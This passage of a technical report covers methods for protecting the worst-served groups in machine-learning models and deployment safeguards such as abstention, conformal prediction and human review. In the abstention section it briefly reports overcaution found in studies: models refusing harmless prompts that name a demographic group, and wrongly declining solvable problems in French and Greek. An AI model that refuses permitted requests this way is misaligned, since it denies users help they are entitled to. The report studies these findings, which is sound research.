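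In theory, too, fixed weights may not be enough. Suppose that training can produce only three models for two groups. The first has losses of 0 and 1, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. Whatever weights the developer chooses, one of the first two models has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the third, so training never selects the third. Group DRO does select it, because 0.6 is the lowest worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but the loss of a neural network is not.

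### Retraining the last layer and training twice

Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, works on a finished model:

1. The developer trains a model in the ordinary way and freezes everything except its last layer.
2. The frozen part converts a held-out set of group-labelled examples into representations.
3. A new last layer learns from these representations, with every group given equal total weight.

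If there are G groups and L_g(h) is the mean loss of a new last layer h on group g, step 3 minimises

[ L₁(h) + … + L_G(h) ] / G + γ‖h‖²

The final term penalises large parameters, and the developer chooses its strength γ by testing several values on parts of the held-out data. The method can work because a model that relies on a misleading cue may still represent the real evidence. In that case, the old last layer gave too much weight to the cue. A new last layer cannot recover evidence that is missing from the representations.

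Just Train Twice (JTT) finds difficult examples without group labels. The developer trains a first model for a short time, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples counted several times. In the example of the misleading cue, a first model that used the cue would get exactly the small group wrong. Counting that group's examples four times would raise their share from 5% to 17%. Above 15%, using the evidence gives a lower average error than using the cue, so training on average loss would now favor a model that uses the evidence.

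Real error lists also contain examples with wrong labels, and counting those several times teaches the model the wrong answers more firmly. In a group with unreliable labels, this could make performance worse.

### Training without group labels

Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose settings. When training twice, for instance, developers must choose the length of the first round and the number of repetitions. They usually pick the values that give the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples for comparing versions of a model. They need group labels for those examples to calculate that accuracy.

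*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) examines how much this hidden use of labels matters. It also introduces a method called MARLA, which works in four steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data.
2. On the other 20%, calculate a score u = 1 − p for each example, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Weight the example in proportion to exp(γu).
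3. Find the few directions in the representations along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Correct the last layer along those directions only.

With γ = 4, an example has about 25 times as much weight if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 10% instead of 90%. Restricting the correction to a few directions is meant to prevent changes unrelated to the model's errors. Without this restriction, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on the bird photographs and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

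The table shows worst-group accuracy for both methods. For the columns without group labels, the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the class (the set of examples with the same correct answer) where the model did worst.

| Dataset | Average-loss training, no labels (%) | Training twice, no labels (%) | Training twice, labelled validation set (%) | MARLA, no labels (%) | MARLA, labelled validation set (%) |
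|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.1 | 90.7 |

Without group labels, training twice was worse than average-loss training on three of the four datasets. Its results with and without labels come from different implementations, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. MARLA depended much less on group labels, but its gain on MultiNLI was only about 3 points, far below the 11 points that group DRO achieved with group labels in the training data.

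Such methods can also do harm where there is no large gap between groups. On GRACE, a registry of heart patients, average-loss training already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. Training twice without labels reduced it to 67.2%. MARLA scored 94.2%, but its gain over average-loss training could be due to chance. MARLA can also treat wrongly labelled examples as difficult ones, and it can't correct a failure for which the representations contain no useful information.

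### When developers know only some of the groups

Group DRO protects only the groups the developer names and can harm a group the developer leaves out. In a hypothetical case, three groups are equally large and the developer knows about only two of them, A and B.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | 10% | 13.3% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 30% | 20% |

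Average-loss training selects the first model. Group DRO on A and B selects the second, because its error rate on the worst known group is 15% instead of 20%. That choice triples the errors in C. The MARLA paper proves that any division into groups contains at least one group whose omission either makes average-loss training as good as group DRO on the remaining groups, or allows group DRO to select a model that is worse for the omitted group.

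The proof does not show how often such harm occurs. In a test on CivilComments, a set of news comments that mention different identities, the researchers revealed labels for only one identity at a time and measured the worst group over all of them. Average-loss training scored 48.0%. Group DRO scored 66.7% when given labels for comments that mentioned Black people, 62.9% for LGBTQ people and 63.3% for Muslims. MARLA scored between 65.2% and 66.8%. Protecting one identity therefore seems to have helped the others, probably because toxic comments are rare for most identities, so training that gives them more weight in one group also improves their detection in others. Rebalancing the last layer by class, without any group labels in training, raised the score to between 61.5% and 63.1%, which fits this explanation.

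The average-loss baseline scored 63.2% in the first comparison and 48.0% in this one, so scores are not comparable across the two. Even a method's apparent gain depends heavily on how carefully the researchers tuned the baseline.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the representations without group labels and uses the labels only afterwards. The method calculates the average representation of each class, then scores each training example by how much closer it is to its own class's average than to the other's. It splits the examples at the median score. The half with lower scores should contain more of the cases that contradict a misleading cue. Training then penalises differences between the two halves. Finally, the researchers retrain the last layer of several saved versions on group-labelled validation data and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

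ProME averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same labels. On CivilComments it scored 78.7%, 6.5 points above the best earlier result. The earlier scores come from other papers with their own procedures, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

One controlled experiment suggests that last-layer retraining accounts for much of the gain in worst-group accuracy. It compared two ways of splitting the examples, using either the model in training or a separate frozen model. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the model in training and 69.0% with the frozen model. Retraining raised these scores to 90.3% and 90.6%, so the first method no longer had an advantage.

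### Which shifts training helps with

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, using the same hyperparameter search for each method. Their main setting had no group labels for training or validation, so methods designed for groups treated each class as a group. "Group DRO", for example, minimised the loss on the class with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the three text datasets and the average over all 12.

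| Method | MultiNLI (%) | CivilComments (%) | Hospital notes (%) | All 12 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 66.4 | 63.2 | 80.4 | 59.9 |
| Group DRO by class | 64.1 | 61.5 | 83.7 | 64.5 |
| Reweighting by class | 64.2 | 59.3 | 84.0 | 63.6 |
| Training twice | 65.1 | 51.0 | 83.8 | 60.1 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 63.8 | 64.4 | 80.2 | 66.2 |
| Class-balanced last layer | 65.4 | 67.8 | 83.4 | 66.1 |

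The two methods that retrain the last layer have the best averages, but those averages overstate how well the methods work on text. Deep feature reweighting's entire average gain comes from four image datasets, and on the other eight combined it did slightly worse than average-loss training. No method in the table beat average-loss training on MultiNLI.

Yang and colleagues also separated the last layer from the rest of the network and balanced the training of each part in turn. Here are the percentage-point changes in worst-group accuracy, grouped by each dataset's main type of shift.

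| Type of shift | Balancing the last layer | Balancing the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and rare answers, ordinary training seems to produce good enough representations, and most of the benefit comes from changing how the last layer uses them. The representations themselves may need to improve when an attribute, such as a dialect, is rare in the training data. Neither changing the last layer nor changing the representations helped when the attribute was absent from training.

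The result for rare attributes may be too pessimistic, because the researchers hid the group labels. MultiNLI has a rare attribute, but its three answers are about equally common, so balancing the data by answer changes almost nothing. Group DRO gained 11 points on MultiNLI when it had labels for the negation groups. Yang and colleagues also find that group labels in training greatly improve methods designed to use them. A developer who wants to help speakers of a rare dialect should therefore expect to label at least some text by dialect.

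Better worst-group accuracy often comes with more false alarms, and average accuracy can also fall sharply. In the figures reported alongside MARLA, deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on the CheXpert X-rays from 41.7% to 75.8% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.1%, which means 95 more errors per 1,000 images. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

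### Small groups that are badly sampled

Group DRO assumes that each group's training examples resemble the group as a whole, which is doubtful for small groups. If a dataset's few messages in a dialect all come from one city, a model could do well on them and still fail for speakers elsewhere.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, address this by letting each group's distribution change as well as its share. Training prepares for the worst case in which the representation of each example in group g can move by up to

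ε_g = ε / √n_g

while its correct answer stays the same. The developer chooses ε. A group with 100 examples gets ten times the allowance of a group with 10,000, because a small sample is a less reliable picture of its group. This resembles the allowance that Sagawa and colleagues add to the loss, but here the inputs themselves change, so the model has to give the right answer to variations it has not seen.

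Jo and colleagues report that existing methods failed when the only change was how the small groups' examples were divided between training and testing, while their own method remained accurate. Whether the idea would help with dialects depends on how speakers from another city differ from those in the data. Small changes to the representations may imitate different phrasing, but they are a poor imitation of words the model has never learnt.

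A different response to uncertain shifts is to accept a fixed level of error and limit how fast performance declines. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, do this by combining several finished models. They set a target loss τ for familiar data and choose the combination with the smallest κ for which

loss on a new distribution ≤ τ + κ · (distance from the familiar one)

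With τ = 0.15 and κ = 0.5, for example, the loss is at most 0.20 at a distance of 0.1. The bound covers changes in how common each answer is. The researchers report better results than group DRO on several datasets, including CivilComments. However, a combination of models can't protect a group on which all of them fail in the same way.

### Preference training for several groups

Chatbots learn from people's preferences between responses, and these people may disagree. If 80% of the comparisons come from one group, training on the average loss mostly fits the model to that group's preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to preference training.

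Their starting point is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses without first building a separate model of what people like. For each response, one compares its probability under the model in training with its probability under the original model. Let r₊ be this ratio for the preferred response and r₋ the ratio for the rejected one. The loss on the pair is

ℓ = −log σ(β · [log r₊ − log r₋]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

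A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the original during training. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 before training, when both ratios are 1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22. If it does the opposite, the loss rises to 1.61.

The group robust version minimises the highest average loss of any group. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

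1. It picks a group with probability proportional to its number of comparisons, and picks one comparison from that group.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ · N / N_g), where N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group.
3. It rescales all the weights to sum to 1.
4. It changes the model to reduce the loss on that comparison, multiplied by the group's new weight and by N / N_g.

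The factor N / N_g compensates for how rarely the algorithm picks a small group. The prompt also states the user's group, so the model can learn to respond differently to each group. This is a major difference from group DRO for classifiers, where the finished model does not see the group. A chatbot trained this way has to be told the user's group or infer it.

Ramesh and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with two groups. When the groups were the same size but had different distributions of responses, weighting by group size had no effect, while the robust method reduced the worst group's loss.

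They then trained Gemma 2B (2024) on survey questions about topics such as politics, religion and technology, using answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the most popular answer in a country counted as preferred, and another answer picked at random counted as rejected. This experiment used a squared loss instead of the logarithmic one, to keep the model from becoming too certain of the preferred answers. Over five runs, the robust method improved both loss and accuracy for the worst group and narrowed the gap between groups.

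Egypt and Japan seem to be the two groups with the lowest initial accuracy, if the study numbers its groups in the order it lists the countries. Both have more data than India or China, so a shortage of examples would not explain their low scores. The algorithm gave them more weight because their loss was high, which a method based on group size alone would not have done.

According to the study, the method offers little when groups are equally large and equally difficult. It can also reduce average performance, so the study proposes a setting that balances the average against the worst group, but leaves the choice of its value to future work. The study also mentions MaxMin-RLHF (2024), a related method that learns a separate measure of quality for each subpopulation, then trains the chatbot for the subpopulation it serves worst.

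### Different answers and worse answers

The survey experiment concerns groups that want different answers. In most of the gaps described so far, the same answer is right for everyone, but some groups receive it less often. For example, a person with a worsening asthma attack needs the same advice in Zulu as in English.

Group robust preference training can help with the second kind only if a group's preferences reflect the quality of the answers. If raters in a group prefer a familiar misconception to an accurate explanation, lowering that group's loss teaches the model to repeat the misconception to them. This could strengthen the pattern that Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspected was causing models to give less educated users less accurate answers. For factual and medical questions, the training data should therefore rank answers by correctness and use the group's preferences for matters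 such as wording and level of detail.

Even for opinions, a national majority is a crude target. The survey experiment counts only the most popular answer in each country, so it treats a 51% majority the same as a 95% majority. Training towards a 51% majority gives the wrong answer for the other 49%, who form a subgroup within the country.

A high loss may also come from disagreement among raters that no training can remove. Suppose raters in group A agree on 90% of comparisons of a certain kind and raters in group B on 60%. The lowest possible average loss is 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. An algorithm that weights groups only by loss will keep giving B more weight, although the model may already predict B's preferences as well as possible. The same problem affects group DRO when one group has less reliable labels. Developers could subtract each group's estimated minimum loss before comparing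 groups, but they rarely know that minimum.

### From small classifiers to large generative models

Nearly all the results on text come from BERT, a model with about 100 million parameters that chose among two or three answers in these experiments. The preference experiment used a model with about 2 billion parameters. These studies show that the methods can work, but not how large the gains would be in a current commercial chatbot.

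The aim of protecting the worst-served group applies to any model with a measurable loss. Memorisation may be less of an obstacle in pretraining, because several words can usually follow a given stretch of text, so the loss cannot fall to zero as it does when BERT memorises its training set. Sagawa and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on generative models, where trade-offs between groups arise naturally. However, a large model could still memorise the examples, as BERT did, during a long fine-tuning run on a small dataset.

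Losses are harder to compare between groups. A medical leaflet is more predictable than a poem, so a higher loss on poetry doesn't mean that the model serves poets badly. Tokenisers also complicate comparisons between languages, because they split some languages into more tokens than others. Suppose a sentence has a total loss of 60 over 30 tokens in English and 75 over 50 tokens in Bengali. The model predicts the Bengali version less well as a whole, but the loss per token is 2.0 in English and 1.5 in Bengali, so group DRO applied to the loss per token would give English more weight.

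Developers would also have to define the groups. A comment classifier may have 16, but a chatbot's users differ in language, dialect, the topics they ask about and many other ways, often several at once. Labelling web text by these traits is expensive and often impossible. Labelling is more realistic in the later stages of training, where datasets are smaller and developers commission many of the examples. Those stages can change how a model uses what it learned in pretraining, but they can add only limited knowledge of a language that was almost absent from the pretraining data.

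### Whether better data does more

Giving a group's examples more weight helps when a model has the information it needs but relies on something else. Weighting adds no information, so it does little about error caused by a small sample, which more data would reduce. In the earlier learning-curve example, a group with 400 examples had an error rate of 15%, of which 10 points came from the small sample. Counting every example 100 times would leave most of those 10 points in place. Collecting another 1,200 examples would halve them, because the sampling part of the error would fall to 2 / √1,600 = 5%.

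Yang and colleagues found that pretraining image models on larger and more diverse datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy, which agrees with what Taori and colleagues found for natural shifts in images. For text, Yang and colleagues compared five language models and found that the basic BERT models were competitive with the others. All five were small, so the comparison doesn't show what pretraining on far more text would do.

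Last-layer retraining is a practical way to choose between the two. It requires group labels only for a held-out set, which is usually much smaller than the training set. The version of CivilComments that Yang and colleagues used, for example, has 24,278 validation comments and 148,304 training comments. If retraining the last layer on balanced data brings a group's accuracy close to that of the others, the representations already contained the necessary information, and the developer may not need more text. If retraining barely helps, better coverage of the group in the training data is more promising, provided that the labels are sound and the inputs contain enough information to determine the answer.

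None of these studies compared the benefit of new data with that of a different training method at the same budget. But in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, rebalancing did not improve on average-loss training for groups missing from the data, so developers have little choice but to add data for those groups. A developer who finds that a medical chatbot fails in Zulu would probably gain more from adding well-written Zulu examples than from giving extra weight to the few already in the training data.

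## What can be done once a model is in use?

After a model's release, developers can limit harm by using software to flag unfamiliar inputs, withhold uncertain answers or pass cases to a person. They can also track errors by group. These safeguards usually reduce errors on average, but most of them work only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In several well-studied datasets, this condition is least likely to hold for the groups on which the model performs worst.

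### Noticing an unfamiliar input

Software can look for three warning signs: low confidence, a large distance from known examples, and disagreement between repeated answers.

Confidence scores use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. A common summary is entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy H is 1 bit. If one has 90% and the other 10%, H is 0.47 bits. Averaging H over a whole answer can hide one uncertain word, such as the dose in a long and otherwise predictable reply. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) therefore combines the average and maximum H into one score. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score detected false answers better than comparable methods that need only one answer, and about as well as methods that generate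 several.

Checks based on entropy can miss errors in fluent text. Entropy measures uncertainty about words, so it can be high for a correct answer that could be phrased in two ways and low for a false one. If a model has thoroughly learnt a misconception, both its average and its maximum entropy will be low.

A distance score compares the model's internal representation of a case with those of known examples. The Mahalanobis distance is

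d = √[(e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)]

where e is the new representation, μ is the average of the known ones, and Σ describes how they vary. Suppose that a representation has only two unrelated numbers, and that a case is three standard deviations from the average on one and two on the other. Its distance is then √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) interprets such distances as signs of familiarity rather than confidence in the answer. A distance score can therefore flag inputs the model handles well and miss inputs it handles badly. GPT-4o mini (2024) answered nearly all the science questions in artificial Singaporean English correctly, so flagging their improbable wording as unfamiliar would mostly have produced false alarms. An asthma emergency described in ordinary English may be scored as familiar even when the model underestimates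 its danger.

The same paper describes a relative version, which subtracts how far the input is from a broad collection of English web text. This is meant to distinguish inputs that are new to the task from inputs that are rare everywhere. But a message in a rare dialect may be far from both references, and the subtraction could then remove the warning.

The third method generates several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version for use across languages. This version converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75, and calculates the entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy. If seven of ten equally probable answers advise a patient to see a doctor today and three advise waiting, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits.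 If all ten advise waiting, it is zero, even if waiting is dangerous.

Comparing a model's responses therefore also fails to catch errors when the model is confidently wrong. ChatGPT Health (GPT-5 mini, 2025) undertriaged the asthma case in 28 of 32 responses to slightly varied prompts, so comparing those responses would mostly have shown agreement.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, trace part of the problem to the conversion of a model's raw scores into probabilities, which keeps only the differences between scores. Two options with raw scores of 12 and 7 get the same probabilities as two with scores of 3 and −2, about 99.3% and 0.7%. Ma and colleagues use the raw scores instead and report better detection of false answers on several benchmarks. Their method could separate some unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones if the raw scores differ between them.

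### Abstention and its threshold

Abstention means that a model declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, when it is unsure. The usual rule sets a threshold τ: the model answers if its confidence is at least τ and abstains otherwise. For a choice between two answers, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, define confidence as

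c = ½ · log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability of the answer the model prefers and log is the natural logarithm. Confidence is 0 at p = 50% and about 1.1 at p = 90%. A threshold of 1 requires p to be at least 88%.

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Raising τ lowers coverage and normally raises average selective accuracy, so a developer has to decide how many unanswered cases to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

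The trade-off can be much worse for one group than for another. The following example has 900 cases from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one.

| Group | Accuracy without abstention | Cases answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 90% | 756 of 900 (84%) | 729 | 27 | 96.4% |
| Smaller | 60% | 48 of 100 (48%) | 30 | 18 | 62.5% |
| Both | 87% | 804 of 1,000 (80.4%) | 759 | 45 | 94.4% |

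Average accuracy rises by more than seven points. Accuracy for the smaller group rises by 2.5 points, and the model declines to answer more than half of that group's cases. If six more wrong answers for the group had passed the threshold, the group's accuracy would have dropped to 56%.

Abstention still prevents 22 wrong answers in the smaller group, which may matter most in an emergency. But it also withholds 30 right answers per 100 people in that group, compared with 9 per 100 in the larger group. Whether the smaller group is better off depends on what happens to the cases the model doesn't answer.

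### Confident errors in the worst-served group

Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets, using BERT (2018) for the text and image classifiers of the time for the images. Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the models abstained more. On the CelebA photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell, because the model was more likely to be wrong on that group's cases when it was more confident. On the bird photographs, a set of chest X-rays and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

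Abstention raised accuracy in every group of MultiNLI sentence pairs, but by different amounts. When BERT answered only the half of the pairs it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

Misleading cues can explain such confident errors. In the X-ray data, the task was to recognise fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube instead, and then confidently miss the fluid in patients not yet treated, for whom a warning would be most useful.

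The researchers checked whether abstention was itself unequal by comparing each model with a hypothetical reference that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but abstains without regard to group. In the example above, the reference would keep 87% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones in each group, so the smaller group's selective accuracy would be about 79% instead of 62.5%. The real models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

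Jones and colleagues analyze abstention using the margin, which equals the confidence c when the answer is right and −c when it is wrong. For symmetric margin distributions, they prove that a group's initial accuracy, together with a condition on the distribution's shape, determines whether abstention steadily raises or lowers its accuracy. For example, suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains when its confidence is below 1. If the average margin is 1.28, accuracy rises from 90% to 98%. If it is −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because more of the confident answers are wrong than right.

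Models trained with group DRO started with similar accuracy in every group, and abstention then improved accuracy in all of them. Group DRO required group labels during training. Developers therefore cannot count on abstention to repair a gap that remains after training.

### Abstention in language models

Later studies of language models show that abstention can vary with the language, the subject and the form of the prompt. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, using a prompt that made every model abstain more often. Gemma 4 31B (2026) and the Qwen3 models (2025) recognised unsolvable problems about equally often in the three languages, but wrongly declined solvable ones more often in French and Greek than in English.

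Adapting a model to a language did not stop it from refusing solvable problems. French-Alpaca-8B abstained most in French and Llama-Krikri-8B in Greek, the languages they were adapted to. Each model recognised more unsolvable problems in its target language but also refused more solvable ones.

Training a model to abstain could create a similar pattern across topics. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards a search agent for abstaining according to its estimated ability on each question. The paper warns that the agent may therefore refuse more questions about minority cultures or in lower-resource languages, where models tend to perform worse, but it does not measure whether this happens.

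Some abstentions have little to do with uncertainty. The current version of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) covers GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (all 2026). It attributes part of their abstention to the structure of the prompt, such as the presence of an "Unknown" option. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), models abstained more often when a question was about non-binary people, sometimes because they rejected its premise. Safety training also causes refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that naming a demographic group could trigger a refusal even when the prompt was harmless. A developer who sees many refusals for one group should therefore find out why before changing the threshold.

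### Coverage guarantees for each group

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has a stated chance of including the correct one. The procedure is short:

1. The developer collects n calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training.
2. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This is the cut-off q, and δ is the miss rate the developer will tolerate.
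4. For a new case, the system keeps every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration cases and δ = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. Suppose q is 0.8, so the system keeps any answer with a probability of at least 20%. If a triage model gives 55% to "within 24–48 hours", 30% to "emergency department now" and less than 20% to each of the other levels, the set contains the first two. A cautious system could then recommend the emergency department or pass the case to a nurse.

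The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This probability is called "coverage", but for an abstaining model, coverage means the share of cases it answers. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though a poor model will need larger sets. The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

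The guarantee also holds only on average. Coverage could be 93% for nine-tenths of users and 63% for the rest, and still be 90% overall. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) cites proofs that coverage cannot be guaranteed for every possible input without assumptions about the distribution. It can be guaranteed for groups. Mondrian conformal prediction runs the procedure separately in each group and gives exact coverage in each, as long as the groups do not overlap.

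Small groups limit what this can achieve. A group needs at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage. With fewer, there is no score in the required position, so the set must include every answer. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With a 90% target, the coverage a group actually gets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and about 9 with nine cases.

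*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to overlapping groups, including groups defined by both the input and the correct answer. Its coverage error shrinks with the square root of the average number of cases per group, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models that can decline to answer, which limits the error rate in every group and subgroup at once. The paper found that the standard method, which controls only the overall rate, failed for some groups. In the main tests, on school science questions from the ARC dataset, the new method kept every group and subgroup within the limit but answered somewhat fewer questions. The strict guarantee applies to a version that splits the calibration data. The version meant for deployment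 has a looser limit. Its extra allowance averaged below 1 percentage point but reached about 34 points in the worst case on a small dataset, which would raise a permitted error rate of 10% to about 44%.

### How a shift breaks the guarantee

If users start to send different kinds of messages, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. *C-GRPO* (2026) bounds the damage when only the inputs change:

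coverage ≥ 1 − δ − ε − 1/(n + 1)

Here ε depends on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. With δ = 12%, n = 999 and ε = 0.3, the bound falls from about 88% to 58%. In the paper's tests, coverage for Qwen2.5-7B (2024) stayed well above the bound when the questions changed from school mathematics to expert-level science. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one shift. A bound of 58% would give a patient little assurance, and developers rarely know the distance for future users.

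When only the shares of known groups change, a system can estimate which group each case comes from and adjust the cut-off. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proves that this restores average coverage if the group estimates meet a specific accuracy condition. The adjustment improved coverage on artificial data. On a language task, both the adjusted and standard methods met the coverage target on average, but the standard method's results varied more. The adjustment cannot help with a group that was absent from the data used to train the system to recognise groups.

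Coverage can also fail when the users stay the same but the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed settings such as model compression and the randomness of word choice after calibration. Across eight language models, four benchmarks and 12 configurations, they found that tests run with the calibration settings could substantially overstate coverage in use. Since heavy compression often harms lower-resource languages more than English, speakers of those languages might lose more coverage, but the study did not compare languages. The practical remedy is to recalibrate the system after every change, with cases from each group.

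### Monitoring by group

Every method that works by group requires knowing who belongs to which group. A chatbot can usually detect the language of a message, but its operator seldom has a record of a user's ethnicity, disability or education. Inferring these traits introduces errors, as happened when a classifier labelled web documents as African-American English.

Asking users directly gives better labels but creates a store of sensitive data, which the operator could misuse or leak. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, now addresses this conflict. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which allows organisations to process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission covers the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them, subject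 to several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use, applies strong security and controls who has access.
- No other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.

These conditions protect users but may make continuous monitoring harder, since a bias can return after the organisation has deleted the data that revealed it. For most systems, the article also does not require organisations to look for bias.

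Lower accuracy in a small group takes a long time to detect, even when the operator knows who belongs to the group. Suppose a service receives 2,000 messages a day, staff check a random 5% of the answers, and 1% of messages come from one group. Staff then check about one answer a day from that group. By the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing two groups, they would need about four months to detect that accuracy is 80% in this group and 90% elsewhere. Detecting 85% against 90% would take more than a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. If one message in 100 is an emergency, the group sends only about 73 emergencies a year. Checking a larger share of the group's messages would help, but only if the operator can identify its members.

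### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Passing uncertain cases to a person helps only if that person corrects the model's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, makes such corrections less likely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

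| Readers | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system was simulated, and real tools may be wrong more or less often, so these figures are not estimates for a clinic. They show how large the effect can be even among experts. In the earlier abstention example, 22 of the smaller group's 40 errors would go to a person. If reviewers saw the model's suggestions and corrected wrong ones as often as these radiologists did, they would correct between four and ten of the 22. The model was confident in the other 18 errors, so reviewers would never see them.

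*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that 223 health professionals diagnosed less accurately with wrong AI advice than with no advice, and that explanations of the advice do not consistently help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study that found automation bias in physicians who used a language model. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 (2023) did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did well.

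Evidence from actual care is more mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and the two sets did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence that physicians catch errors, because the trial did not separately compare the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

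These results concern errors in general and don't show whether reviewers catch fewer errors for some groups of patients. That seems likely when a reviewer doesn't know the patient's language or dialect. Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's answer might reduce automation bias, though each case would take longer.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage, and certain systems in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

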